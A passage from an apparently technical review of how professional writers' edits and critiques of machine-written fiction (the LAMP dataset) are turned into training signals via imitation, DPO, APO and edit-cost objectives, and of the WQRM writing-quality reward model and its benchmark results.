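But the 0.80 does not mean that copy-editors agree better than the LAMP writers, because Shaib and colleagues' method counts it as perfect precision when neither person marks anything. They compared the articles paragraph by paragraph. The articles averaged 871 words, and A1 marked only about six spans in each and A2 about four, so many paragraphs must have had no marks from either. A3 marked nearly 13 spans per article, and about four times as much text as A2.

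The table shows how well the three agreed on whether a news article had each fault, and in which kind of text that fault best predicted a verdict of slop.

| Fault | What it covers | Agreement (AC1) | Best predicted the verdict in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | False or misleading statements | 0.76 | Short answers |
| Bias | One-sidedness, or a missing point of view | 0.67 | News |
| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 0.51 | Short answers |
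| Density | Many words, little information | 0.45 | News |
| Coherence | Ideas that do not connect | 0.39 | News |
| Relevance | Material that does not serve the task | 0.22 | News |
| Tone | Unnatural, wordy or ill-suited language | 0.20 | News |

AC1 is the kinder measure here as well. Cohen's kappa was no higher than 0.23 for any fault, and it was negative for tone.

Across both kinds of text, relevance, density and tone were the strongest predictors of the verdict, and the copy-editors agreed least about two of them. They agreed most about false statements, which anyone can check. This is not encouraging for fiction, where there is little to check. Shaib and colleagues matched LAMP's categories for cliché and awkward phrasing to their own category for tone, and those two make up 45% of the edits in LAMP.

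The copy-editors also weighed faults differently. On news, A1's verdicts were associated with density, relevance, factuality and bias, and A2's with density alone. No fault reliably predicted A3's verdicts. Texts with more marked spans were more likely to be judged slop, with an overall correlation of 0.63, partly because the instructions told the copy-editors to mark spans if they had already called a text slop.

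### Noise, omission and taste

When one writer cuts a phrase and another leaves it, the data doesn't show why. One of them may have been tired or careless. The second writer may have missed the phrase but would accept the cut, or may have read the phrase and liked it. A trainer should treat these three cases differently.

Carelessness adds noise, and the usual remedy is to pool everyone's work so that the errors cancel. LAMP surely contains some noise, since a batch took three hours and Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that writers may have grown tired. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people read the responses they choose between, found that readers tended to skip the later parts. It also notes that it is hard to tell a difference of opinion from low confidence or uneven work.

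If noise is the main problem, a trainer should have one writer edit each paragraph and spend the money on more paragraphs, which is roughly how LAMP was built. But pooling edits cancels only independent errors. Five writers together edited more than half of LAMP, and if one of them repeats a habit across 120 paragraphs, a model will learn it as a rule of good prose.

Riley and colleagues tested directly whether annotators miss errors. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations of news, then reviewed a set of marks without knowing whether they came from themselves, a colleague or a program. The marks of two translators working independently overlapped rather little, with a character F1 between 0.31 and 0.35. Character F1 is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the characters each person marked. (The writers who marked 40 and 60 characters would score 0.60.) But when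 translators reviewed a colleague's marks, they kept 62% to 67% of them unchanged and deleted only 21% to 25%. They had also missed errors themselves, and added 30% to 41% more marks when they reread their own work.

Some of this acceptance may have been deference. To check, the researchers planted false errors at random places in a few documents. The translators deleted 71% to 82% of them and left 13% to 25% as they were, though one translator accepted nearly four in five. Deference explains part of the acceptance, but probably not most of it.

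Writers may accept fewer of each other's marks than translators do, because they have no original text to check a suspected error against. Still, W16's silence about the "unsettling sense of mystery" does not show approval. Writers who ranked finished paragraphs usually preferred a colleague's edited version to the draft, with moderate agreement, but this shows only that they accepted the edits as a whole, not that they accepted each one.

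If editors often miss flaws, it helps to have several of them edit each text, or to have a second editor review the first one's changes. A model trained to imitate the edited version also learns to reproduce the words nobody changed, including any clichés the editors missed. Training on comparisons between the draft and the edited version should largely avoid this, because the unchanged words appear in both and cancel out.

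*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) provides the best evidence for real differences of taste. They gathered ratings of 1,471 stories by 101 readers and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of topics and swings in emotion. They then trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences and compared which features the models relied on. The readers fell into two groups. The group with most of the lay readers gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the group with most of the critics and professional writers gave more weight to themes, sentence rhythm and shifts of feeling. Literature students were split between the two.

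The lay readers and the critics had mostly rated different stories on different scales, so the datasets may explain some of the gap. Marco and colleagues also warn that treating experts as one group may hide differences in their training and taste. LAMP's writers would all count as experts, and W12's inventions and W16's deletions seem to reflect such differences.

Pooling edits can do harm when writers' tastes differ. A model trained on both W12's and W16's edits may cut in one place and add flourishes in another, producing a paragraph that neither would have written. Training one model per writer avoids this, but ten of LAMP's 18 writers edited 25 paragraphs or fewer. That might be enough to estimate how much weight a reader gives each of 17 measurements, though it is very little for learning how someone rewrites a sentence. An easier compromise would be to train one model on everyone's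 edits, with each edit labeled by writer.

The evidence does not support a single cause for all the disagreement among writers. Much of the disagreement over which words to mark probably arises because writers leave some problems unmarked, and much of the disagreement over labels arises because the categories overlap. Differences in taste seem the most likely reason that writers repair the same problem differently. A trainer could sensibly pool the spans that several writers mark but keep each writer's replacements separate.

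### Whether varied edits keep prose varied

Chakrabarty and colleagues see this disagreement as an advantage. They argue that editing improves machine prose and keeps it from becoming uniform, because writers choose different spans and rewrite them in their own styles.

The riddle partly supports them, since one machine sentence became three different ones. But they did not measure whether the edited paragraphs, as a group, vary more than the drafts. Most edits in LAMP reword a phrase without changing its meaning, so different writers' versions of a paragraph usually keep the same structure and order of events.

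Studies of other kinds of writing give some reason for doubt. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that people's edits to machine-written computer science abstracts varied at both the word and sentence level, and that extensive changes were often ineffective. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reviews earlier research on edited text and concludes that editing brings a text closer to its author, but that the text still measures as machine-like. Neither paper concerns fiction, and professional writers may well do better.

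Even if the edited paragraphs are varied, a model trained on them could write in a single style. When the writers' edits are pooled, the model mostly learns the changes they have in common, such as cutting a trailing clause or replacing "began to drift" with "drifted". Each writer's individual inventions occur only once and are much harder to learn.

Researchers could use the 50 shared paragraphs for part of a proper test. They could measure how similar the drafts are to one another, then do the same for the versions by W3, W12 and W16, and for the output of a model trained on all three writers' edits. If the model's paragraphs were more alike than the writers' were, the variety would have been lost in training.

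## Turning edits and critiques into training signals

One of LAMP's writers changed "the sky seemed to hover between dawn and dusk" to "the sky hovered between dawn and dusk". To train a model on that edit, someone must first turn it into a number that the training program can raise or lower. Misra and colleagues find three signals in an edit, and each is a way to compute such a number from the same record of an instruction x, a draft y and an edited version y′.

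Their formulas use two probabilities. The first, π(y | x), is the probability that the model being trained would write y in response to x. The second, π_ref(y | x), is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this round of training.

### One edit, three signals

The simplest signal treats the edited version as a text to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to maximise the average, over all the edits, of

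log π(y′ | x)

This logarithm is a sum with one term for each small piece of the text. The writer left six of the edited sentence's seven words unchanged, and each of those six counts as much as "hovered" does. The formula doesn't include the draft, so it gives the model no information that the writer objected to "seemed to".

This is why imitation fails when the editor only partly repaired a poor draft. A model imitating the edited description of the quiet room would learn "a sense of stillness" along with the improvement.

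The second signal is a preference for the edited version over the draft. Misra and colleagues use DPO, which maximises the average of

log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] )

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula and β is a constant the trainer chooses. Each logarithm inside the large brackets is a log-ratio, which compares the model with its frozen copy. Suppose training has moved the log-ratio to +2 for the edited sentence and −1 for the draft. The model is now about 7.4 times as likely as before to write the edited sentence, and about 0.37 times as likely to write the draft. With β at 0.1, the number inside the large brackets is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. The logistic function turns 0.3 into 0.574, whose logarithm is −0.554. Trainers usually flip the sign and minimize the result, which is called the loss. Here the loss has fallen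 to 0.554 from 0.693 at the start, when both log-ratios were 0.

This signal is still valid when an edit fixes only some of the text's problems. It is misleading if the edit made the text worse, or if the editor had some purpose other than improving it, such as meeting a quota of synonyms.

The third signal is a cost, the edit distance between the two versions. Turning the draft into the edited sentence takes two deletions ("seemed" and "to") and one substitution ("hovered" for "hover"). Misra and colleagues divide by the length of the draft, which is nine words, so the cost c is 3/9, or 0.33. They then fit a cost model f, which reads a draft and predicts how much editing it will need, by minimising the average of

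(f(x, y) − c)²

A prediction of 0.50 for the sky sentence would have a squared error of about 0.03. The language model then learns by reinforcement learning to write texts with a low predicted cost, and the trainer adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

minimise the average of f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

This signal fails when the amount of editing is a poor measure of how bad the draft was. Cutting "each bite narrating a history of resilience and hope" removes nine words, so it counts as three times as many changes as the repair to the sky, whether or not the fault was three times as serious. In LAMP, edit distance was only loosely related to the writers' scores. The signal also discards the replacement text, the part that took a writer's skill.

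Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because it may lead the model to write texts unlike any that people have edited, and the cost model's predictions for such texts are unreliable. Misra and colleagues therefore take a pessimistic approach, using the highest prediction from all the cost models that fit the data about equally well. They concede that this is impractical to compute in general, and they analysed the cost method but did not test it.

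### Why an edit can count as a preference

DPO learns from choices between two finished texts. A writer who edits a sentence hasn't made such a choice, so it isn't obvious that DPO should apply to edits. Its derivation from the Bradley–Terry formula shows what conditions an edit would have to meet for DPO to apply.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the older procedure, in which a model earns a reward r for each text and pays a penalty for departing from the reference model. The model that does best under those terms has a known form:

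π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

It writes what the reference model writes, but favours texts with high rewards, and a small β makes it favour them more strongly. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible text, so computing it is expensive. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for both texts, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, leaving the DPO formula. The trainer needs no separate reward model because the log-ratios replace its scores.

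Misra and colleagues supply the missing link with an assumption about how users edit, which they call the balance equation. Write q(y′ | x, y) for the probability that a user who sees y turns it into y′, and π* for the ideal model. They assume that for any two texts

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

Suppose the ideal model is twice as likely to write the plain sky sentence as the one with "seemed to". Then users who see the "seemed to" version must be twice as likely to change it to the plain one as users who see the plain version are to make the reverse change. If the reference model writes the "seemed to" version three times as often as the plain one, the data will contain 3 × 2 = 6 edits from "seemed to" to plain for every edit the other way. The plain sentence will then be the edited version in six out of seven of these pairs.

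The ideal model has the form that Rafailov and colleagues derived, with the expected edit cost c(x, y) as a negative reward. Substituting that form into the calculation cancels the reference model's habits and leaves

P(y′ is the edited version) = σ( (c(x, y) − c(x, y′)) / β )

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so the edits can be treated as comparisons in which judges usually picked the text that needed less work.

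The balance equation can hold even if editors are lazy, as long as they are equally lazy in both directions. That is doubtful for prose, because cutting is easier than inventing. An editor could cut Mila's email-writing job from the LAMP story in seconds, but an editor who saw only the draft would have to think of it. Cuts would then be more common than the quality of the two versions warranted, and a model trained on them would learn to prefer the shorter text partly because it was easier to produce. Deletions outnumber insertions in LAMP by more than two to one, though much of the deleted text surely needed cutting.

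### What the theory proves

Misra and colleagues add a second assumption, that a user has a probability of at least γ of turning any draft straight into the best possible response. Together, the two assumptions imply that editing moves a model's writing towards the ideal. They measure the gap between two models on a scale from 0, where both write each text with the same probability, to 1, where they never write the same text. One round of editing multiplies the gap between the model and the ideal by at most 1 − γ. If the gap is 0.5 and γ is 0.2, the edited texts are at most 0.4 from the ideal.

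A model that imitates the edited texts inherits whatever gap is left. With enough edits, its shortfall from the ideal is at most

ε + a constant × (1 − γ) × (the original gap)

More data shrinks the first term, ε, but not the second. Halving ε takes about four times as many edits.

Their guarantee for DPO has no such leftover term. With enough pairs, the shortfall can be as small as the trainer likes, even if every edit was partial. But the number of pairs needed depends on how well they cover the texts the trained model might write. If coverage is poor, DPO may need a great many pairs.

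The cost method also has no leftover term, and its guarantee doesn't rely on the balance equation. The guarantee does require a simple relationship between a text and its cost, and a reference model that already writes something close to the ideal text fairly often. Misra and colleagues therefore recommend imitation when editors repair drafts thoroughly or the drafts were nearly right, DPO when coverage is good, and the cost method when the other two are likely to do poorly but the cost is easy to predict. Their experiments with simulated users supported part of this advice, since imitation did worse when the edits were partial.

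These results give an amount of data that is enough for each method, but a method may need less, so one with a worse guarantee may still do better in practice. The "ideal" model here is the one whose texts people would edit least, with an allowance for staying near the reference model. By this measure, a bland paragraph that nobody edits would count as excellent.

The assumption about γ fits an email better than a short story. Three LAMP writers repaired the simile about the unsolvable riddle in three different ways, and it is hard to say which was the best possible response or how likely any writer was to produce it. If γ is close to zero, the theory guarantees almost nothing for imitation. Imitating good edits may still help, but the evidence would have to come from experiments.

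### When both texts become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If training had moved them to −3 for the edited sky sentence and −6 for the draft, instead of +2 and −1, the difference would still be 3 and the loss would still be 0.554. But the model would be about a twentieth as likely as before training to write the edited sentence, and about one four-hundredth as likely to write the draft.

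*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the probability of the preferred texts falls along with the loss. Since probabilities add up to 1, the probability of other texts must rise. The displacement is benign if those texts are as good as the preferred ones, and the paper calls it catastrophic if they are much worse.

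In their simplest experiment, they asked a small model, OLMo-1B, to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. They fine-tuned it on the answers they wanted, then used DPO on a single prompt to make it prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, while the probability of some other words, including "Yes", rose. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

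The cause is how a model represents words. It has a list of numbers for every word it might write, and it picks the next word by comparing those lists with another list that represents the text so far. "No" and "Never" have similar lists, so training that makes "Never" less likely also makes "No" less likely. The training moves the model in the direction of the difference between the two lists. Subtracting one list from the other removes most of what the words share, and the direction that remains may have little to do with "No" and may happen to favour "Yes". Razin and colleagues show that something similar holds for whole texts, with the model's internal representation of each text in place of the lists for single words.

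This matters for line edits because the two versions in an edit pair are similar by design. In the sky pair, the words before the first change ("the sky") have the same probabilities in both versions and cancel out. The words after it ("between dawn and dusk") follow different words in each version, so training raises their probabilities in one version and lowers them in the other. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built its Llama 3 models, reports that models trained on pairs in which both responses contained the same formatting markers sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. It suggests that this kind of conflict was the cause. The developers took the markers out of the loss.

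CH-Wang and colleagues also saw DPO fail badly on pairs that differed by a single repair. For the sky sentence, DPO might shift probability to a third description that no writer has looked at.

Razin and colleagues conclude that trainers should choose pairs of sufficiently distinct texts, while D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend pairs that differ as little as possible. Both can be right, because a small difference makes it clearer what to learn, but the standard DPO loss handles small differences poorly.

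Razin and colleagues dealt with this by dropping the pairs whose two texts were most similar in the model's internal representations. This worked in their refusal experiment, but with writers' edits it could discard the most precise corrections. It might still keep some light edits, because counting shared words did not reliably identify the harmful pairs.

### Changing the loss

A trainer can also keep the similar pairs and change the loss. DPO-Positive adds a penalty to the DPO loss whenever the preferred text becomes less likely than under the reference model. It would penalise log-ratios of −3 for the preferred text and −6 for the rejected text, but not +2 and −1.

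Anchored preference optimization (APO), by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, sets a direction for each text separately. Write r(y′) and r(y) for β times the log-ratios of the edited version and the draft. The two main variants have these losses:

APO-zero: −σ(r(y′)) + σ(r(y))

APO-down: σ(r(y′)) − σ(r(y′) − r(y))

APO-zero raises the probability of the edited version and lowers that of the draft. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the draft's more. The table shows all three losses for the sky sentence, with β at 0.1. Lower numbers are better, but they can only be compared within a column.

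| Stage of training | Log-ratio of edit | Log-ratio of draft | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit more likely, draft less | +2 | −1 | 0.554 | −0.075 | −0.025 |
| Both less likely | −3 | −6 | 0.554 | −0.071 | −0.149 |

APO-down clearly favours the last row. APO-zero favours the middle row only slightly, and its protection comes mainly from how hard it pushes each text. DPO always pushes the edit up and the draft down with equal force, while APO-zero pushes harder on whichever text has moved less from its starting point. In the last row that is the edit, which gets an upward push about 7% stronger than the downward push on the draft. At the start of training, APO-zero and DPO push in the same direction, so APO-zero corrects a slide more than it prevents one.

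The variant deliberately makes a writer's edited version less likely because it is meant for a case D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe, in which the model already writes better than the preferred texts. Such a model can learn from the edit to avoid "seemed to" without learning to imitate the rest of the paragraph.

The best variant depends on which model wrote the preferred answers, and the wrong one can lower a model's score. When a stronger model had lightly revised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers, training on the pairs with APO-zero raised its score on a test of hard questions by as much as 7.65 percentage points. DPO raised the score by at most 0.55 points, and APO-down lowered it by at least 1.05. When weaker models had written most of the preferred answers, APO-down did best.

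CH-Wang and colleagues tried DPO, DPO-Positive and both forms of APO, and APO-down performed best on their validation data for every kind of pair built from revisions. They had already fine-tuned the model on the finished rewrites, so making those rewrites even more likely would probably have helped little.

For LAMP, the choice depends on the model being trained, since a good current model may already write better than some of the edited paragraphs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest using a reward model's scores to choose a variant for each pair. LAMP's writers scored every edited version, and those scores could help if the trainer can score the new model's own writing on the same scale.

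The third remedy is to add an imitation loss, which rises whenever the preferred text becomes less likely, to the DPO loss. Meta's developers did this for Llama 3, giving the imitation loss a weight of 0.2 and setting β to 0.1. Misra and colleagues also combine the two losses, to balance the strengths of imitation and preference. Razin and colleagues show mathematically that the added loss helps against displacement, though dropping similar pairs worked better in their refusal experiment. With writers' edits, the imitation loss also brings back the problem with partial repairs. The model again learns to reproduce "a sense of stillness", though less strongly than from imitation alone.

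### What trainers do with a critique

A critique such as "this could be any restaurant" doesn't include a better sentence that a model could be trained to imitate or prefer, so in most of this research a language model writes one.

The early work was on summaries. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues had a model summarise 100 Reddit posts, and the researchers wrote a comment on each summary. The model then used the comment to produce 20 revisions of the summary. A program picked the revision closest in meaning to the comment, on the theory that comments often describe what the text should have said, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions. Evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to ones by Reddit users 51% of the time, with a standard error of 5 percentage points because there were only 100 test posts.

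The method depended on a model that could follow a comment. When the researchers asked models to remove specific offensive words from a sentence and change nothing else, the largest version of GPT-3 got it exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.7%. Models could barely revise prose in response to a comment in 2022, which helps explain why the approach is so recent.

A year later, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, hired annotators to comment on 5,000 summaries, each time naming the most important shortcoming. Picking the revision closest to the comment now worked no better than picking at random, probably because many people had written the comments and they varied more. So the researchers turned the critique into a score. They showed a language model the original summary, the comment and a revision, asked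 whether the revision incorporated the comment, and computed

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The researchers averaged the scores from five wordings of the question and kept the best of five revisions.

In a comparison of ways to choose a revision, this critique-based score did worse than a crude rule. It picked a better revision than chance 56% of the time, while taking the longest revision did so 65% of the time. Length may be a reasonable guide for short summaries, which tend to leave things out, but it would be a bad one for LAMP, where writers cut far more often than they added.

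The chosen revisions addressed the main point of the comment only 57% of the time, compared with 31% for revisions by a model that had not seen the comment. A model fine-tuned on the chosen revisions still beat new human-written summaries 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. That gap is small, but it is surprising that the revisions worked at least as well as training data, because people rated the human summaries higher. Scheurer and colleagues found that the revisions were easier for the model to learn, apparently because they were closer to what it would have written. A lightly edited draft may have the same advantage over a paragraph that a writer composes from scratch, at least for the model that wrote the draft.

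CH-Wang and colleagues turn critiques into preference pairs. A model repairs the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right, and each new version is paired with the previous one and marked as preferred. This produced 1,303 pairs from 277 annotated answers. They point out that a half-repaired answer may be worse than the original if its style is no longer consistent, so the preferred version in a pair may not be better.

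A trainer could build the same kind of chain from LAMP's ordered record of edits, but the two texts in each pair would be almost identical, and the standard DPO loss is least safe on such pairs.

### Edited, chosen, rejected

Meta had already used edits and critiques on an industrial scale. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, annotators compared responses from two different models, chose the better one and recorded how strongly they preferred it. They could then improve the chosen response by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback to revise it. Some prompts therefore had three ranked responses (edited > chosen > rejected).

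Ranking the edited draft above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one, gives three preferences. Chosen over rejected is an ordinary preference label, edited over chosen is an edit pair, and edited over rejected should usually show the largest difference in quality. Editing also partly solves the problem of two bad drafts, because the annotator can at least repair the one they choose. For tasks in which the model used tools such as a search engine, annotators were instructed to edit one of the messages if both had major problems.

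Meta trained its reward model on these rankings but discarded pairs with similar responses. Both the reward model and DPO used only pairs in which the annotator had called the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". This filtering might have removed light line edits. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also read Meta's process as aiming at larger differences in quality rather than minimal changes.

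The Llama 3 paper describes the edited responses as "a portion" of the preference data and does not compare models trained with and without them. About 82% of the comparisons were in general English, a category that covers answering questions and following precise instructions. Meta's use of edits shows that a large developer thought they were worth paying for, but its annotators were mostly improving a chatbot's answers, few of which would have resembled a page of fiction.

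## Reward models trained on writers' edits

DPO can make both texts in an edit pair less likely, but a reward model avoids that problem because it only has to score the edited version above the draft. In 2025 Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a family of models called WQRM (Writing Quality Reward Model) on LAMP. On a benchmark the same researchers assembled, the best version picked the better text 74.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's o3. GPT-4o scored 40.9%, which is worse than guessing. Much of WQRM's lead comes from comparisons between human and machine writing, where software built to detect machine text does just as well.

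### Four examples from each pair

In LAMP's paragraph about waiting in a car during a storm, the draft scores 3.3 and the edited version 7.0. Chakrabarty and colleagues turned each such pair into four training examples. Two are comparisons, in which the model reads both paragraphs and answers 1 or 2 to pick the better one. The pair appears once in each order, so a model can't do well by favouring whichever paragraph comes first. In the other two, the model reads one paragraph and predicts its score.

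The 1,000 training pairs therefore yield 2,000 comparisons and 2,000 scores. The researchers trained some versions on comparisons, some on scores and some on both.

The storm edit raised the score by 3.7 points, but in a comparison it counts the same as an edit that raised the score by half a point. The scores record the size of each increase, although the writers were rating their own edits.

### A small model with two outputs

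The best WQRM is built on ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model that processes text but does not generate it. ModernBERT converts each paragraph into a vector, a long list of numbers, by pooling its last layer's outputs for every token. Two final steps, called heads, turn the vectors into predictions.

The scoring head takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and squeezes it into the range from 1 to 10. With v for the vector, and w and b for the weights and constant that training adjusts, this amounts to

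score = 1 + 9 × σ(w·v + b)

A sum of 0 gives a score of 5.5, and a sum of 0.7 gives about 7.0. Training minimises the squared error. For the storm draft, if the model predicted 5.5, the squared error would be (5.5 − 3.3)², or 4.84.

The comparison head has no weights of its own. It computes the cosine similarity of the two paragraphs' vectors, a measure of how nearly they point in the same direction. The right answer depends on which paragraph comes first, but swapping two vectors doesn't change their cosine similarity, so the vectors themselves must reflect the order. They can do so because ModernBERT processes the two paragraphs together, which lets each vector depend on the other paragraph and on which came first.

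The version trained on scores alone reached 73.4% on the benchmark, the one trained on comparisons alone 67.7%, and the one trained on both 74.3%. Adding comparisons to scores improved results on only one of the five datasets, one in which people wrote both texts, and slightly worsened them on LAMP itself. From here on, "WQRM" means the version trained on both.

### Llama and the borrowed critiques

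The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, to write its verdict as text. It did worse, at 60.6% when trained on both kinds of example and 47.9% when trained on scores alone. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that the cause was their resource-saving fine-tuning method or the loss. The loss is a plausible explanation for the trouble with scores, because it treats each number as a separate symbol. It therefore doesn't inherently penalise an answer of 2 more than an answer of 6 when the right answer is 7. The Llama version also gave whole-number scores, which must often have tied, and the researchers broke ties at random.

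The critiques that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for LAMP helped Llama considerably. Claude worked from five examples by two professional writers, some comparing two paragraphs and others assessing one, all with supporting quotations. Putting the critiques in the training prompts raised the score of the Llama version trained on comparisons from 57.6% to 70.2%, even though the test prompts contained no critiques. Training Llama to write the critique along with its verdict worked slightly less well, raising the score to 67.3%.

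Most of the improvement came from the two datasets that compare published fiction with machine-written versions. Accuracy on one of them, Art or Artifice, rose from 45.1% to 80.5%, while on LAMP it rose only from 71.7% to 74.9%. In its critiques, Claude complains of "overwrought metaphors and clichéd language", which are common in machine prose. The critiques may have helped Llama recognise machine prose more than judge writing.

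### What the benchmark contains

The Writing Quality benchmark combines five datasets. Each item has an instruction, two texts and a label for the better one.

| Dataset | Texts compared | Who chose the better text | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | *New Yorker* flash fiction and machine versions with the same plot and style | Nobody (the human text counts as better) | 560 |
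| Art or Artifice | Twelve *New Yorker* stories and three machine stories for each | Three experts | 72 |
| LAMP test set | Machine drafts, writers' edits and machine edits | Three professional writers | 603 |
| Style Mimic | Passages by award-winning authors and imitations by MFA students | Nobody (the author's text counts as better) | 150 |
| LM Arena | Chatbots' answers to creative requests | Members of the public | 1,959 |

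Chakrabarty and colleagues count 4,729 judgements, but they count every pair outside LM Arena twice, once in each order. There are 3,344 distinct pairs. Experts compared the two texts in only 675 of these, and in another 710 the label is based on an assumption about who writes better.

The overall score is the plain average of the five percentages, so the 72 pairs from Art or Artifice count as much as the 1,959 from LM Arena.

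| Judge | Synthetic Mirror | Art or Artifice | LAMP | Style Mimic | LM Arena | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WQRM | 99.8 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
| Best Llama version | 100.0 | 80.5 | 74.9 | 43.0 | 52.8 | 70.2 |
| Pangram, an AI detector | 100.0 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 85.4 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 90.3 | 68.1 | 54.2 | 34.0 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
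| GPT-4o with five examples | 39.5 | 68.8 | 40.3 | 67.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |

GPT-4o can distinguish the texts in Synthetic Mirror, even though it scored only 7.5%. A judge that couldn't would score about 50%. GPT-4o usually picked the machine's version, which is the wrong choice by the benchmark's labels, so reversing its answers would give 92.5% accuracy.

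Skywork's 60.5% suggests that general reward models may be poor judges of prose. The same model scores 93% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models that mostly covers instruction following.

WQRM's 10-point lead over o3 depends heavily on two datasets. Without Synthetic Mirror, the lead shrinks to about 4 points, all of which come from LAMP, where WQRM had trained on similar pairs and o3's choices matched the writers' less than half the time. On the other three datasets, o3 averages 70.8% and WQRM 66.3%. The two are level on Style Mimic and o3 leads by only three or four pairs on Art or Artifice, but its lead on LM Arena is too large to be luck.

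WQRM picks human prose over machine prose, and edited drafts over unedited ones, much more reliably than o3 does. That skill is narrower than judging writing in general, but it may be exactly what a developer trying to repair machine prose wants.

### Quality or the traces of a machine

WQRM's training data doesn't distinguish good writing from human writing. In every LAMP pair, the version marked as better also has more human-written words. A model trained on these pairs could learn that "a tapestry of resilience" is bad prose or that it is typical of a machine, and it would get the same pairs right either way.

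Pangram estimates whether a machine wrote a text. The researchers used it to judge pairs of texts by treating the one it rated more likely to be human as the better one. This was enough to score 100% on Synthetic Mirror and slightly higher than o3 overall. On pairs that did not compare human writing with machine writing, Pangram was close to chance.

A model could also do well on part of Art or Artifice just by detecting human writing. Each set of one human story and three machine stories makes six pairs, and three of those include the human story. (The paper's appendix gives the share as a quarter, which doesn't fit its own description.) If the experts always preferred the human story, a perfect detector that guessed on the remaining pairs would score about 75%, close to Pangram's 72.6%. On the same assumption, WQRM could have scored its 80.6% by choosing correctly in every pair with a human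 story and in about 61% of the machine-only pairs. That would be better than guessing, but there are only 36 machine-only pairs.

WQRM's perfect score on Synthetic Mirror may also depend on something that readers ignore, because expert readers do not prefer human writing every time. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 MFA-trained writers and three language models imitate 50 acclaimed authors, then had readers choose between the results without knowing who wrote them. Expert readers preferred the human imitation in 82.7% of cases when the models worked from instructions and examples. The human texts in Synthetic Mirror are by the acclaimed authors themselves, so experts might choose those more often, but probably not every time.

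When the models were fine-tuned on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the machine's imitation 62% of the time. Those comparisons would test WQRM much better than Synthetic Mirror does, because a reward model that merely recognised human writing would tend to disagree with the experts.

Newer models still leave these traces, so a reward model can still use them. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, cleanly separate human text from the output of models trained to be assistants.

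Some evidence suggests that WQRM learned more than this. It scored 72.6% on LAMP, while Pangram scored 56.5%, so WQRM must be using something that the detector does not measure. Length may be one such factor, because writers cut more than they added. The benchmark results don't include a judge that always chose the shorter paragraph, which would have been a useful comparison.

WQRM scored 67.3% on Style Mimic, and it can't have done so by detecting AI writing, because people wrote both texts. GPT-4o reached the same score with five examples in its prompt. A judge can also score well by recognising a famous author's work, and some of the judges may have had those published passages in their training data.

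The 51% on LM Arena is harder to excuse. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that crowd judgements are noisy, and they surely are, but o3 reached 59.6% on the same labels. The public may want something different from what professional writers want, as general readers did in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) estimates that, on writing quality, readers with MFA training would choose a fine-tuned model's text over a human writer's 58% of the time, and college-educated general readers 70%. A reward model trained on MFA writers' edits would probably disagree with such general readers.

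Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that WQRM had been trained only on machine-written paragraphs and their edited versions, so it was not fully able to reward better human writing. Before using it to rate award-winning authors, they retrained it with 180 paragraphs by published writers, all scored 7.5 or 10. This trained the model to recognize good human prose, but every added example also paired human authorship with a high score, which could lead the model to treat human writing as good in itself.

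### A judge that had never seen machine prose

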